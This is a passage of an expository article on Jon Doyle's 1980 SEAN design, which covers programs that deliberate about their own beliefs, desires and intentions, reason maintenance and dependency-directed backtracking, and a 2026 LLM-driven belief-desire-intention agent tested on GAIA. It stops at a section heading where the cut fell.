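# Programs that deliberate about and revise their own beliefs, desires, intentions and procedures

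## What is a program that reasons about its own attitudes, and why was one wanted?

A program that reasons about its own attitudes keeps an explicit record of what it believes, wants and intends to do, and reasons about that record as it would about any other subject. It can look up why it holds a belief, set out reasons for and against keeping it, and drop it. Several researchers in artificial intelligence designed such programs in the late 1970s. Their programs were symbolic, meaning that they stored knowledge as sentences in a formal language and used rules of inference to derive new ones. The fullest design is SEAN, the subject of Jon Doyle's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980).

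Suppose such a program assumes that Wednesday's meeting will be in the usual room, having no reason to think otherwise. Then it learns that another group has the same room all Wednesday. The two beliefs conflict, and logic alone cannot determine which to give up, since giving up either would restore consistency. Under Doyle's design, the program traces the reasons for each belief back to its assumptions, lists the revisions that would remove the conflict, and weighs the arguments for and against each. For example, if the news about the other group came from last month's calendar, that would be a reason to doubt it. The example adapts one in John McCarthy's *Supplementary Proposal to Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (1980), which requested money to continue Doyle's work at Stanford.

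The vocabulary consists of everyday words used in narrower senses. A *belief* is something the program currently takes to be true. A *desire* is satisfied when some condition comes about by any means, while an *intention* is carried out when the program acts on it, whether or not the action succeeds. If the program desires to know where the meeting is, a passer-by who mentions the room satisfies the desire. If it intends to telephone the organizer, it has carried out the intention once it has called, even if nobody answers. The program's *attitudes* are its beliefs, desires and intentions, each together with the reasons recorded for it. *Reflection* is the program's inspection of its own current attitudes or reasoning in order to act on what it finds, and *deliberation* is making a decision by gathering options and arguing for and against them. Doyle took no side on whether a program can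 literally have a psychology, and did not claim that human minds work this way.

### From the advice taker to the control problem

The wish for such a program goes back to the advice taker, which McCarthy (1960) proposed in *Programs with Common Sense*. People would be able to improve the program just by making statements to it. McCarthy had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences.

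Existing programs kept their problem-solving know-how in code. Arthur Samuel's checkers player could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, because Samuel had anticipated that kind of improvement, but it could not arrive at a new strategic principle. McCarthy wanted the know-how written in the same language as the facts, so that one new sentence could change how the program worked. "In order for a program to be capable of learning something," he wrote, "it must first be capable of being told it." He wanted all but the most routine aspects of a program's behavior to be improvable, including the mechanism that made the improvements.

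In McCarthy's worked example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to be at the airport. From sixteen premises (the desk is at home, so is the car, one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and so on), the advice taker deduces an instruction to walk to the car, and obeys it. The deduction is easy, but it is hard to supply the deduction routine with those sixteen premises and few others. McCarthy saw this, and thought that any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that choose the premises. He suggested that the program might look at its goal, then at facts filed under that goal, then at facts filed under more general versions of it, following a short list of instructions that would hardly ever change.

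In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked and said the decisive question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy answered that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small example and predicted that solving them there would make larger cases easy. This left Bar-Hillel's question open, and picking out the relevant facts was still the main obstacle twenty years later.

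By then researchers called it the problem of control. A program could use the sentence "all humans are fallible" forwards, concluding that someone is fallible as soon as it learns that they are human, or backwards, checking whether someone is human only when it needs to know whether they are fallible. The sentence doesn't specify which to do. A program that draws every conclusion it can will be overwhelmed, because in most domains the vast majority of possible deductions have no bearing on the problem at hand, as Doyle (1976) observed in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*. The number of possible lines of reasoning grows exponentially with their length. With ten applicable rules at every step, there are a million different lines six steps long.

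PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed around 1970, was an influential attempt to control this. The programmer marked each rule for forward or backward use. When a line of reasoning failed, the system automatically returned to its most recent choice and tried the next alternative, whether or not that choice had contributed to the failure. Sussman and McDermott (1972), in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, objected that this automatic backtracking encourages inefficient algorithms and hides what is happening from the user.

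Doyle thought PLANNER had a deeper problem than backtracking, which he called the inaccessibility of control information. A PLANNER program kept a record of what it was currently doing, the control stack, but only the underlying LISP code could refer to it, not the assertions and rules the program reasoned with. One of Doyle's examples is a backward rule for proving that block A is above block B: find a block C that is below A and above B. If A and B stand apart from each other, the rule sends the program looking for C, then for a block D between A and C, and so on without end. A person watching would say "don't use that rule on isolated blocks", but PLANNER could not be given this advice, because it had no way to express advice about using rules. Doyle also recalled a standing joke about PLANNER-based robot bank robbers, which would trip over a pot of gold on the way to the bank and still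 go on to rob the bank, because they kept no record of what the robbery was for.

### Making control explicit

The first repair, in Doyle's 1976 proposal, was to record with each fact the other facts it rested on. After a failure, the program could then go back to a choice that had contributed to it and leave unrelated choices alone. De Kleer, Doyle and colleagues (1977), in *Explicit Control of Reasoning*, applied the same method to control. They represented the problem solver's control state explicitly and linked it by recorded dependencies to the rest of its knowledge, so the program could reason about control as it reasoned about anything else. The general idea came partly from Pat Hayes. Kowalski (1979) credits him with first proposing that computation is controlled deduction, and Doyle credits him with having long urged that programs control their reasoning by reasoning about control.

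In June 1978 Doyle's thesis proposal, *Reflexive Interpreters*, turned this into a plan for a whole program. The interpreter is the procedure that repeatedly picks an action and executes it. Doyle argued that an advice taker can be built in two ways. One is to give bare facts to an interpreter intelligent enough to use them, but that assumes the intelligence one set out to build. The other is to keep the interpreter simple and give it a language rich enough to express guidance as well as facts. Doyle chose the second. The interpreter would run a three-step loop: find the applicable actions, choose one, and execute it. Any step could be a quick built-in operation or could call on the program's full powers of reasoning.

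That allows advice about the program's own situation. One of Doyle's examples is a rule that if more than five options are available, the program should try to reorganize its database so that fewer look relevant. The rule addresses the number of options rather than which one to take, so a program can follow it only if it can notice that it has too many. Doyle also concedes that a program that handled every step this way would be far too slow, so frequently used plans would have to be compiled into fast procedures that skip the checking.

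### The argument for a program that can change anything

The thesis, which Doyle submitted in May 1980, opens with a more general case for the design. It comes as a series of propositions, "loosely called an argument", with a parable about a prehistoric farmer alongside. In compressed form:

1. The world keeps changing, so an agent has to adapt in order to survive.
2. To adapt is to change either one's surroundings or oneself.
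3. Acting effectively takes thought, and this includes thought about one's own thinking.
4. The hardest part of deciding what to do is choosing among the many possible courses of action.
5. Reasons of incomparable kinds dominate such choices, so that the conflict is often between right and right.
6. An agent's power over its surroundings is limited, so it must be ready to change any aspect of itself, or else accept injury when it does not change.

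Doyle concludes from the sixth proposition that an intelligent machine should be able to deliberately change any of its facts and procedures, including the built-in ones.

The third step is fairly well supported. Doyle's farmer plans a shelter by thinking first about the various clays and where to dig them, and only then about where to build. The best site turns out to be a flood plain, where adobe is useless. Each thought was sound, but they came in the wrong order, and the farmer could have caught that only by thinking about the thinking itself. The example shows that such reflection sometimes helps, though not that it always does, and Doyle expected the program to take the vast majority of its steps without any.

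Doyle's argument for the fifth step is more doubtful. Doyle criticizes programs like MYCIN, a medical system that combined evidence through numerical strengths. Fluid in the abdomen (ascites) and swelling of the face are both evidence of sodium retention, and sodium retention is evidence of cirrhosis, yet facial swelling counts against cirrhosis. Chaining fixed strengths together would wrongly count facial swelling as evidence for cirrhosis. But a probabilistic model can avoid this error, still using a single scale, by making the weight of one finding depend on the others. So the example supports making weights sensitive to context, but it doesn't support the claim that some values are incomparable. Doyle's better example is the farmer who has to divide the land among the children and finds that fairness, safety from enemies and old promises favor different divisions. Even here, Doyle needs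 to show only that a decision procedure should not force every reason onto one scale in advance. Someone who thinks all values are ultimately comparable could accept that.

The sixth step is the weakest. Even if for every change in the world there is some change in the program that would help, it does not follow that every part of the program must be open to change. Over the years, an accounting program might need to revise any of its entries and most of its rules, but never its arithmetic. Even when changing a part could help, that benefit has to be weighed against the risk that the program will change it by mistake. Doyle's wording also allows an agent to accept injury instead of changing, which is sometimes the better choice, but the moral about machines omits this option.

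Doyle has a separate argument for leaving nothing sealed off. A program can only search blindly at a level it can never inspect, and an enormous search may one day depend on any given fact. This is a good reason to let the program *inspect* everything. Letting it *rewrite* everything is a further step, and mostly isn't needed to answer the complaints about PLANNER. A program that could read its own control record and take in new advice about its rules would escape the endless search for blocks even if its core procedures stayed fixed. McCarthy had been more cautious, exempting the most routine behavior from improvement and keeping the standing orders nearly constant.

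In a seventh proposition, Doyle wants the designer to give a machine some values at the start, to keep it from casually altering itself out of existence. But if the program can change anything, built-in or not, it can change those values too. The values are supposed to guide the program's deliberations, yet they protect it only as long as those deliberations leave them in place.

Doyle guessed offhand that keeping all these records would multiply a program's space requirements by about 100, but argued that discarding them would take even more resources, because programs without them fall back on exponential search. This argument assumes that good records bring the growth down to something roughly linear. If they do, a program that takes 100*n* steps on a problem of size *n* overtakes one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* reaches 10. Doyle had no measurements to support the assumption,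 and no complete working version of SEAN existed. Earlier programs that Doyle had written in this style spent a quarter of an hour of processor time on trivial problems and ran out of memory, and Doyle expected that proper testing would need machines a thousand times larger.

The Stanford proposal of June 1980 was correspondingly modest. McCarthy asked for $62,055 to fund thirteen months of Doyle's work, starting that October, on programs that decide what to do by introspection and internal argument. The work would be mainly conceptual, partly because the ideas needed more theory and partly because programs that keep a trace of their own reasoning might need more memory than Stanford's computers could give a single process. McCarthy and Doyle expected to have planned a system by the end of 1981.

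## How does such a program represent its own beliefs, desires and intentions?

SEAN stores all its knowledge of the world and itself in units that Doyle calls theories. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and all their consequences, but in SEAN it is a data structure with three parts: a language (the symbols the theory may use), a set of facts stated in that language, and a partial model that links some of the symbols to objects inside the computer. In the theory of arithmetic, for example, the symbol + is linked to the LISP procedure for addition, so SEAN can compute a sum without proving it. Doyle took much of this structure from FOL, a working program by Richard Weyhrauch that could reason about its own theories.

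Each of the program's concepts is a theory of this kind. Concepts have names, so one theory can contain statements about another. The program makes new concepts by copying old ones and changing the copies. The simplest example is ADDER, a theory with one axiom, A1 + A2 = SUM. To add 3 and 4, the program copies ADDER, links A1 to 3 and A2 to 4, and computes 7 for SUM. Adding the axiom A1 = A2 turns ADDER into a doubler, and two doublers in a row make a quadrupler. If the program needs to quadruple a number and then add one, it can cancel the addition axiom in the second doubler and put A1 + A2 + 1 = SUM in its place.

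The cancellation works because every statement in a copy is only an assumption, which the program can drop if it has a reason to. This keeps descriptions of exceptions short. For example, the members of a family may look alike even though each lacks a different one of the typical features, so that no feature is common to all of them. Ordinary logic needs a long list of alternatives to describe them, while SEAN describes each member as a copy of the typical one with a single statement cancelled. But no statement in a copy is guaranteed to stay. Doyle makes the difference between a default and an essential feature depend entirely on how willing the program is to give the statement up, including when the program is copying a description of itself.

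### The theory ME

The whole program is also a theory, and its name for itself is ME. ME is a modified copy of another theory, PERSON, which states that a person has sets of concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and procedures. ME contains the symbol ME, linked to the theory itself, so the program can make statements about its whole state of mind, such as whether a possible new belief is consistent with everything it believes now. A second symbol, I, normally has the same link, but the program can temporarily link it to its model of another person for hypothetical reasoning.

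An attitude consists of a concept and a label. Suppose the program has a concept, Raining, that describes a state of affairs in which it is raining now. It makes three copies, R1, R2 and R3. If ME contains the statement BELIEF(R1), the program believes that it is raining. DESIRE(R2) means that it wants rain, and INTENTION(R3) means that it intends to bring rain about. For a belief, the program also makes ME a copy of R1, so the contents of R1 become statements of ME and the program can reason from them directly. The program keeps the reasons for having the concept of rain separate from the reasons for believing that it is raining.

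Doyle wanted all of this in a single sort of language so that the program could reason about its intentions in the same terms as about anything else. But the statements in ME are what the program believes, and DESIRE(R2) is one of them. Strictly speaking, then, SEAN has beliefs about its desires, and nothing further that would count as desiring. The component that keeps track of reasons also handles only beliefs. Doyle had adopted this as a working hypothesis and had come to doubt it by the time of the thesis, but kept it for lack of a finished alternative. Whether SEAN has desires beyond these beliefs may not matter much for its behavior, since the interpreter acts on whatever ME lists as a desire.

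### Desires and intentions instead of goals

AI researchers usually spoke of a program's "goals". Doyle could find no explanation of what the word meant, and concluded that people used it sometimes for desires and sometimes for intentions.

Desires and intentions have different contents. A desire amounts to "condition X holds". An intention refers to itself and amounts roughly to "I act to bring about X by carrying out this very intention", an analysis that Doyle takes from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Searle. The program can therefore tell more easily whether it has carried out an intention than whether a desire has been satisfied, because it needs to know only that it acted in the right way and doesn't have to check the world.

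Desires also differ in strength, which affects the order in which the program pursues them. Intentions have no strength, only an order of execution. Desires and intentions both have tenacity, meaning how hard it is to make the program give them up. Tenacity is independent of strength, so the program may abandon a strong desire before a weak one.

The distinction is most useful after the program has acted, when it has to decide whether a procedure needs repair. The table shows the four cases for a program that has telephoned the organizer to find out where a meeting is.

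| Effect of the call | Example | Consequence for the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Desired and intended | The program learns the room. | No repair needed. |
| Intended but not desired | The program reads out the whole agenda because its plan includes this step, though it has no wish to. | Doyle calls this compulsion and gives no remedy. Presumably the program should ask why it has the intention. |
| Desired but not intended | The organizer mentions that a report the program was waiting for is ready. | The program might build a new procedure to get this effect on purpose. |
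| Neither desired nor intended | The call wakes the organizer. | Patch the procedure to avoid the effect. |

The bank robbers in the PLANNER example desire the pot of gold they trip over, but they do not intend to find it. A program that records only the goal of robbing the bank cannot recognize that finding the gold has already given it what it wanted. Doyle points out that the table of desired and intended effects is still too simple, because not desiring an effect is different from desiring its absence.

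Doyle admits that the plans in the thesis hardly use the distinction between desires and intentions, since most of them proceed step by step through intentions. Only one sketch uses it, a method for solving hard problems. If solving A and B together would solve the problem, the program adds desires to solve A and to solve B, and does the same for every other way of breaking the problem down. These desires record many possible partial solutions at once, so something the program learns while pursuing one may satisfy another. If it formed intentions immediately, it would explore one path at a time.

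Desires and intentions are theories too. Each contains an aim (the condition to be achieved), input and output variables, and a record of progress. An intention to subtract can have a copy of ADDER as its aim, with SUM and A1 as inputs and A2 as the output. Different inputs and outputs turn the same aim into an intention to add or to double. The progress record includes whether the intention is pending, active or finished, and whether anything blocks it, such as a missing input or an unfinished earlier step. Doyle calls the unblocked pending intentions the frontier, and the program normally works only on those.

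### A plan is part of a state of mind

Earlier systems separated planning from execution. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, produced a sequence of actions, and a second program called PLANEX executed it. If an action failed, PLANEX went back to STRIPS for a new plan. Doyle rejected this separation because no planner can foresee every failure, and because reasoning in SEAN is itself a kind of action, so a program that had to finish planning before it acted could never start planning.

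SEAN plans while it acts. Besides steps, desires and intentions, its plans can include assumptions to hold while the plan runs, policies for decisions that are likely to come up, and definitions of other plans. For example, someone negotiating for a house assumes that the seller will sell once they agree on terms. A plan for giving a talk might include a policy of answering hard questions with "I don't know" instead of improvising. A plan for cooking with grease can include a procedure for putting out fires without water and a policy of preferring it to the usual procedure, so that the cook doesn't have to work out which one applies while the pan is burning.

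When the program chooses a plan for some intention, it makes ME a copy of that plan, and everything in the plan becomes part of the program's current state of mind. The statement that ME is a copy of the plan depends on the program using the plan for this intention and on the intention being unfinished. Once the program finishes or abandons the intention, the statement lapses and the plan's contents drop out of ME, so the program doesn't have to remove them one by one.

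SEAN stores its values as policies, and its plans can bring in temporary policies, so its values change with what it is doing. While it is giving the talk, it prefers to reply "I don't know", but if someone asks the same question the next day, it may try to answer. Policies outside any plan can last indefinitely, and they operate alongside the temporary ones from current plans.

Deciding when to withdraw a plan turned out to be hard. If the program uses its plan for getting to some place only to reach a stop on the way, it can discard the rest of the plan when it arrives at the stop. But if it opens the door of a room to check that the lights are off, it should still carry out the plan's step of closing the door after it has looked inside, because that step serves a separate policy of discouraging burglars. SEAN partly solves this by letting a plan have one main step. When that step is done,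 the program may go on to whatever was waiting for the result. In a plan for serving dinner, cooking is the main step of preparing the food, so the program can serve the food before washing the pots. Doyle leaves open which leftover steps the program can safely drop.

### TORPID, the interpreter

The interpreter turns these stored attitudes into behavior. Its most careful version, TORPID, has at its center a plan called MACRO-TORPID, which repeats the following cycle:

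1. Decide which desires to pursue, and form intentions to pursue them.
2. Find the intentions on the frontier.
3. Choose one of them.
4. Find methods for carrying it out.
5. Choose a method.
6. Mark the intention as active.
7. Carry it out. If the method is a primitive, which runs directly as code, execute it. If it is a plan, add the plan to ME.
8. Continue, which normally means starting the cycle again.

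In steps 1, 3 and 5, the program forms an intention to make a decision, so it can argue for and against the options as it would in any other decision. Steps 1 and 3 are separate because desires and intentions can't be compared on a common scale, and because it makes no sense to decide to intend what one already intends. Normally every desire eventually becomes an intention, unless a policy provides a reason against it, such as the program already having too much to do. Doyle described this account of intention formation as an initial proposal, and probably an unsatisfactory one.

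The program uses method statements for steps 4 and 5, which link a type of aim to a procedure that can achieve it. For example, one method statement might link finding a room to consulting the calendar, and another might link it to telephoning the organizer.

MACRO-TORPID is meta-circular, meaning that it is written in the language it interprets. Its steps are intentions, like the steps of any other plan, and an intention does nothing until an interpreter carries it out. If a second copy of MACRO-TORPID interpreted the first, a third would have to interpret the second, and so on, so the program would never do anything.

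A short LISP program called MICRO-TORPID solves this. It goes through roughly the same cycle with the default choices built in, and it works only on intentions that come from MACRO-TORPID. To start SEAN, someone gives it a single intention, to continue, and runs MICRO-TORPID. MICRO-TORPID looks up the default method for continuing, which is MACRO-TORPID, adds a copy of that plan to ME, and begins carrying out the copy's steps. Since there are no desires to pursue yet and nothing useful on the frontier, a backup procedure asks the user for a task.

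If the user enters an intention to find out where the meeting is, MICRO-TORPID ignores it, since it did not come from MACRO-TORPID. It moves on to MACRO-TORPID's next step, choosing an intention, which selects the user's task. The following steps find the two methods, choose the calendar, and look up the room. If they had chosen a telephoning plan instead, its steps would have joined ME as candidates for later cycles. Finally, the program reaches the instruction to continue and adds a new copy of MACRO-TORPID.

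The regress ends at MICRO-TORPID because the machine runs its LISP code directly, so nothing has to interpret it as a set of intentions. SEAN can therefore deliberate about what to do and how to deliberate, but it is always running some code that it isn't deliberating about.

The program doesn't have to be this careful all the time. Continuing is an intention like any other, so the program can change the method it uses to continue. A plan for a delicate task can switch to TORPID in its first step and back to a faster interpreter in its last. The faster interpreter deliberates and records less, which leaves gaps in what the program can later find out about its own actions.

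### What existed, and what it would have cost

In May 1980, SEAN's parts were in different states of completion. Doyle had partly implemented the language for theories several times, but every version made complete copies where the design called for copies that the program would reconstruct when needed. The system for recording reasons revised an earlier one that many programs had used extensively, but nobody had fully implemented or tested the revised version. The interpreter extended a working program, Drew McDermott's NASL. Doyle had tried several versions of the interpreter on small problems, though none was as complex as TORPID. The deliberation methods had been tested only as part of these interpreters.

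Doyle gives three reasons why no complete version existed: lack of time, confusion about how to build the databases, and inadequate computers. Earlier programs in this style had been nearly impossible to debug, because each new error took several hours to appear and the program had to restart after each correction. Doyle therefore called for machines a thousand times larger, and thought they might be affordable within a decade. Ordinary computers passed that size long ago, so memory is no longer the obstacle.

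Doyle defended the overhead of keeping records by arguing that discarding them would bring back exponential search. The argument repeats a remark by Doyle's thesis supervisor, Gerald Sussman: "It is too expensive *not* to record and use this information." Sussman and Richard Stallman had already accepted a fixed overhead for such records to spare a program the needless searches of ordinary backtracking.

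The argument is good for searches that happen because a program has forgotten why it did something, but weaker for the search through the records themselves. To find a method for an intention, SEAN has to determine which of its stored aims cover the one at hand, which can take many inferences. The more the program records, the more it has to look through. Doyle planned to use quick lookup procedures for routine cases and the program's full reasoning powers for difficult ones, but the thesis contains neither the lookup procedures nor the plans for the difficult cases. The part of SEAN that would have to answer Bar-Hillel's old question about picking out the relevant facts therefore did not exist. According to Doyle, the slow early programs made no wasted inferences, so their slowness shows that the constant factors in their running time were large. It doesn't show that total running time would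 grow only in proportion to the size of the problem, because the programs never got as far as a large one.

### A 2026 agent that writes down its attitudes

SEAN also lacked knowledge. Doyle had no sizable body of facts about any subject except the program itself. A language model can now supply general knowledge and put a problem into whatever form a program requires. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a University of Utah agent in which a language model writes the beliefs, desires and intentions. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a tradition of agent design that goes back to the 1980s.

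In one test question, the model must work out how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon at record marathon pace. It first writes down abstract beliefs about the type of problem ("task requires computing a ratio"), concrete beliefs with names and values, and a desire. It turns the desire into an intention with a test for completion, then looks for a suitable plan in its library or writes one if there is none. The plan here is to look up the pace and the distance, divide, round and answer. After each step, the agent checks independently whether the step produced the intended belief. If not, it makes a new plan using whatever it has learned so far. After every three intentions, by default, the model reviews the library and keeps, rewrites or deletes plans based on their records of success and failure.

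The agent represents its current beliefs, its intention, its past intentions, and its plans with their track records, and it can revise the plans. The "self-awareness" in the title is more limited and refers to prompts that describe how later stages will use what the model writes. For example, the prompts instruct the model to write a completion test that code can check, because code will check it. This information about the agent is true and useful, but the designers wrote it, and the review that revises the plans doesn't cover it. The Utah agent's cycle is ordinary code outside its beliefs, whereas the interpreter's cycle in SEAN is a plan inside ME.

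The main thing missing is a record of why the agent holds each belief. A belief is labelled with its source, such as the user or a web search, but not with the inference behind it, and a new belief replaces any older one with the same name. If the agent discovered that it had the wrong pace, nothing in its store of beliefs would show that the computed time depended on that pace. Lawton and colleagues plan to add records of where beliefs come from, a way of resolving conflicts, and a policy layer that checks for consistency before the agent commits to an intention, but none of these exists yet. The agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, but it lacks the means of arguing about them, which was central to SEAN's design.

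Its intentions would also count as desires under Doyle's definitions, because they succeed when a condition holds, however that comes about. The usual condition is only that a belief named "final_answer" exists, so it cannot catch a wrong answer. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 hours, when the expected answer was 17.

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on the 53 easiest-level questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires multi-step reasoning and tools such as web search. The agent used a small language model, Qwen3-8B. With three attempts at each question and feedback on wrong answers, it got 7 right (13.2%), six in the first round and one in the second. With a single attempt it got 5 right (9.4%), whether it started with an empty library or with the 52 plans from the three-round run. People score about 95% on these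 questions, and early agents based on GPT-4 scored about 30%.

The saved plans did help with the Moon question, where the agent looked up the right quantities and answered 16.95, which the exact-match scoring counted as wrong. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the library overlapped too little with the questions to raise the score, although the plans came from a run on the same benchmark questions, which should have given them an advantage. The researchers attribute most of the failures to unreliable web searches and to the agent often searching the web when it should have opened a file. That may be right, but they did not run Qwen3-8B on the same questions without the explicit attitudes, so we can't tell from the scores whether writing the attitudes down helped.

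## How do recorded reasons let the program give up an attitude?

Unlike the Utah agent, SEAN records the inferences behind each belief. Its reason maintenance system (RMS) keeps these records and uses them to determine which attitudes SEAN currently holds. The RMS is a revised version of the program that Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, called a truth maintenance system (TMS). Doyle changed the name because the program deals with reasons, not truth.

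SEAN gives up a belief by adding a reason for some other belief, which causes the first one to lose its support. It never erases the first belief.

### What a justification contains

The RMS has a *node* for each statement that the program might believe. A node can have several justifications, each of which records one inference. The usual form is the support-list justification, (SL *inlist* *outlist*), where both lists contain nodes. It is valid if every node on the inlist is *in* and every node on the outlist is *out*. A node is *in* if at least one of its justifications is valid, and *out* otherwise.

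"In" and "out" differ from "true" and "false" because a statement and its negation have separate nodes, so the program may have reasons for one of them, for both, or for neither.

Premises, deductions and assumptions differ only in which lists are empty:

- A premise has the justification (SL), which is always valid.
- An ordinary deduction has nodes in its inlist and none in its outlist.
- An assumption has at least one node in its outlist. For example, the program can assume that the weather will be nice, with general advice to be optimistic in the inlist and "the weather will be bad" in the outlist.

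Doyle illustrates this with a program that is scheduling a meeting. It starts with three nodes:

| Node | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | The meeting is on Wednesday. | (SL (N2)) |
| N2 | The meeting is not on Wednesday. | none yet |
| N3 | The meeting is at 1 p.m. | (SL (R37 N1)) |

R37 is a rule that any Wednesday meeting has to be at 1 p.m. N2 has no justification, so it is out, and N1 and N3 are therefore in. When the program finds another engagement on Wednesday at 1 p.m., a second rule, R9, gives N2 a justification that lists R9 and the facts about the engagement. N2 comes in, so N1 and N3 go out. If the other engagement is cancelled, N2 goes back out, and the beliefs N1 and N3 return without the program having to infer them again.

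Desires and intentions work the same way, because SEAN stores them as statements in ME. If the program wants rain because the garden is dry, its desire for rain goes out once the garden is wet, unless it has another reason for wanting rain.

### Six nodes and seven justifications

A more abstract example in the thesis shows why the validity rule isn't enough by itself. The last column of the table shows the result after the program adds an eighth justification, J7, which makes node 3 a premise.

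| Node | Justifications | Status | Status after adding J7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J1: (SL (3)) | out | in |
| 2 | J2: (SL (1)) | in | out |
| 3 | J3: (SL (1)) | out | in |
| 4 | J4a: (SL (2)); J4b: (SL (3)) | in | in |
| 5 | J5: (SL) | in | in |
| 6 | J6: (SL (3 5)) | out | in |

At first, nodes 1 and 3 have no support except each other, so both are out. Node 2 is in because node 1 is out, and node 4 is in because node 2 is in. Node 5 is a premise. Node 6 needs both 3 and 5, and 3 is out, so node 6 is out too.

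The validity rule would also allow nodes 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to be in and node 2 to be out, with 1 and 3 supporting each other. The RMS prevents this by requiring every node that is in to have a *well-founded* argument, a chain of valid justifications that never leads back to the node itself.

When the program adds a justification, the RMS updates the nodes as follows:

1. If the new justification is invalid, or its node is already in, record it and stop.
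2. Otherwise, mark the node as unsettled, along with every node whose status might change as a result. For J7, these are nodes 3, 1, 2, 4 and 6. Node 5 keeps its status.
3. Look for marked nodes whose status follows from unmarked nodes alone, settle them, and remove their marks. J7 has no conditions, so node 3 comes in.
4. Do the same for the nodes that depend on the ones just settled. Node 3 brings in 1 and 4 and, together with 5, also 6. Node 1 puts node 2 out.
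5. If some nodes are still marked when nothing more follows, their justifications contain a loop, which needs separate treatment.

Node 4 is in both before and after the change, but its support has moved from J4a to J4b. A program that kept only a list of its beliefs would register no change, but SEAN would give a different answer if asked why it believed node 4.

### Loops with one solution, two solutions and none

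Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, states the general condition. A reason is a triple (*I*, *O*, *c*) of an inlist, an outlist and a conclusion. Given a set of reasons *R*, a set of nodes *N* is a legal state if it meets two requirements:

- For every reason in *R* with *I* ⊆ *N* and *O* ∩ *N* = ∅, the conclusion *c* is in *N*.
- Every node in *N* has a noncircular argument from valid reasons in *R*.

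Depending on the loops in *R*, there can be one legal state, several, or none.

Loops like the one between nodes 1 and 3 are common and harmless. If the program believes that X + Y = 4, it can infer Y = 3 from X = 1, and X = 1 from Y = 3. Suppose it records both inferences and then loses its independent evidence for the two values. Checking each justification separately would leave both values in forever, but the RMS puts both out.

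Other loops have two solutions. If "to be" has the justification (SL (not-to-be)) and "not to be" has (SL (to-be)), exactly one of them must be in, but the records don't determine which. Doyle wanted the RMS to form an intention to decide, so that the program could deliberate about the choice, but the 1980 version chose at random.

A node F whose only justification is (SL (F)) cannot be consistently labeled in or out, because it would be in exactly when it is out. The scheduling example comes close to this case. The other engagement conflicts with the meeting only because the meeting would be at 1 p.m., so a full record of the reasons for N2 would include N3. But N3 depends on N1, which is in only if N2 is out. With N1 in, N3 and N2 would come in and put N1 out, which would then put N3 and N2 out and bring N1 back in.

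Doyle's example avoids the loop by leaving N3 out of the justification. The RMS also has a more principled method, the conditional-proof justification, which records that a conclusion follows from a hypothesis without making the result depend on that hypothesis. In this example, it would record that assuming N1 leads to a conflict, so N2 would depend only on the two rules and the engagement. Doyle knew of no algorithm for evaluating such justifications in full, so the RMS replaces them with support-list justifications that are equivalent at the time. How accurate these replacements are in general was an open problem.

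### Making every justification open to challenge

If a loop has no solution, the program has to give up one of the recorded inferences. But Doyle wanted the program to change its beliefs only for reasons, and deleting a record would change them without one. The thesis therefore turns each justification into a belief that the program can argue against.

To justify a node N with (SL *I* *O*), the program creates two more nodes. J is the statement that *I* and *O* support N, and D is the statement that J is defeated. The program then stores two justifications:

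- J: (SL (D))
- N: (SL (J + *I*) *O*), where J + *I* is the original inlist with J added

The inference now works only while J is in, and J is in unless the program has a reason to believe D. To reject the inference, the program justifies D. This justification gets its own pair of nodes, so the program can later reject it in the same way, which brings J back in.

Unsatisfiable circularities can arise in SEAN, although Doyle concludes that they "never arise". Under the new scheme, the node F has the justification (SL (J) (F)), J has (SL (D)), and D has no justification. D is therefore out and J is in, so F is in if and only if it is out. The loop disappears only when the program justifies D. J then goes out and F's only justification fails, so F is out.

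The scheme provides a repair that deletes nothing and that the program can explain and undo. The program still has to detect the loop and find a reason for D, and some reasons would fail. Suppose it justifies D on the grounds that J is currently causing trouble, and lists J in the inlist of that justification. D would then put J out, which would put D out and bring J back in, creating another loop without a solution. However, Doyle's description of the updating process still allows the RMS to discard a justification as a last resort.

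### Finding the assumption behind a contradiction

The RMS does not interpret its nodes, so the program has to mark the ones that represent contradictions. When one of these nodes becomes believed, a procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking* finds an assumption to give up.

Suppose the program assumes three things, in this order: Ann's meeting is on Wednesday at one (A), her seminar is on Wednesday at one (B), and the printer works (C). It also has the premise that Ann attends both events (P). A contradiction node K, "Ann is in two places at once", has the justification (SL (A B P)). The backtracker then does three things:

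1. It traces the reasons for K back to assumptions and finds A and B. PLANNER would have started with C, the most recent choice.
2. It picks one of the two, say A. (How a program should pick is a matter for a later section.)
3. It justifies the node in A's outlist, "the meeting is not on Wednesday at one", with (SL (B P)).

A and K go out, while B and C stay in. If the seminar moves to another day, B goes out, the new justification fails, and A comes back in. As long as the program keeps this justification and believes B and P, it won't assume A again.

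The backtracker defeats assumptions but never removes premises or justifications. If K followed from premises by deduction alone, K would stay in, and the program would go on believing a contradiction. SEAN should avoid this problem, because each of its justifications includes the assumption that the justification has not been defeated. The backtracker could therefore give up one of the steps that led to K without removing any premise.

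de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, shows on a small search problem how much work the records can save. Three variables can each be 0 or 1, each value requires an expensive calculation, and two constraints link the results. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 expensive calculations. Returning to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14. Eight of those are avoidable, mainly because they repeat earlier work, which leaves six.

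### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

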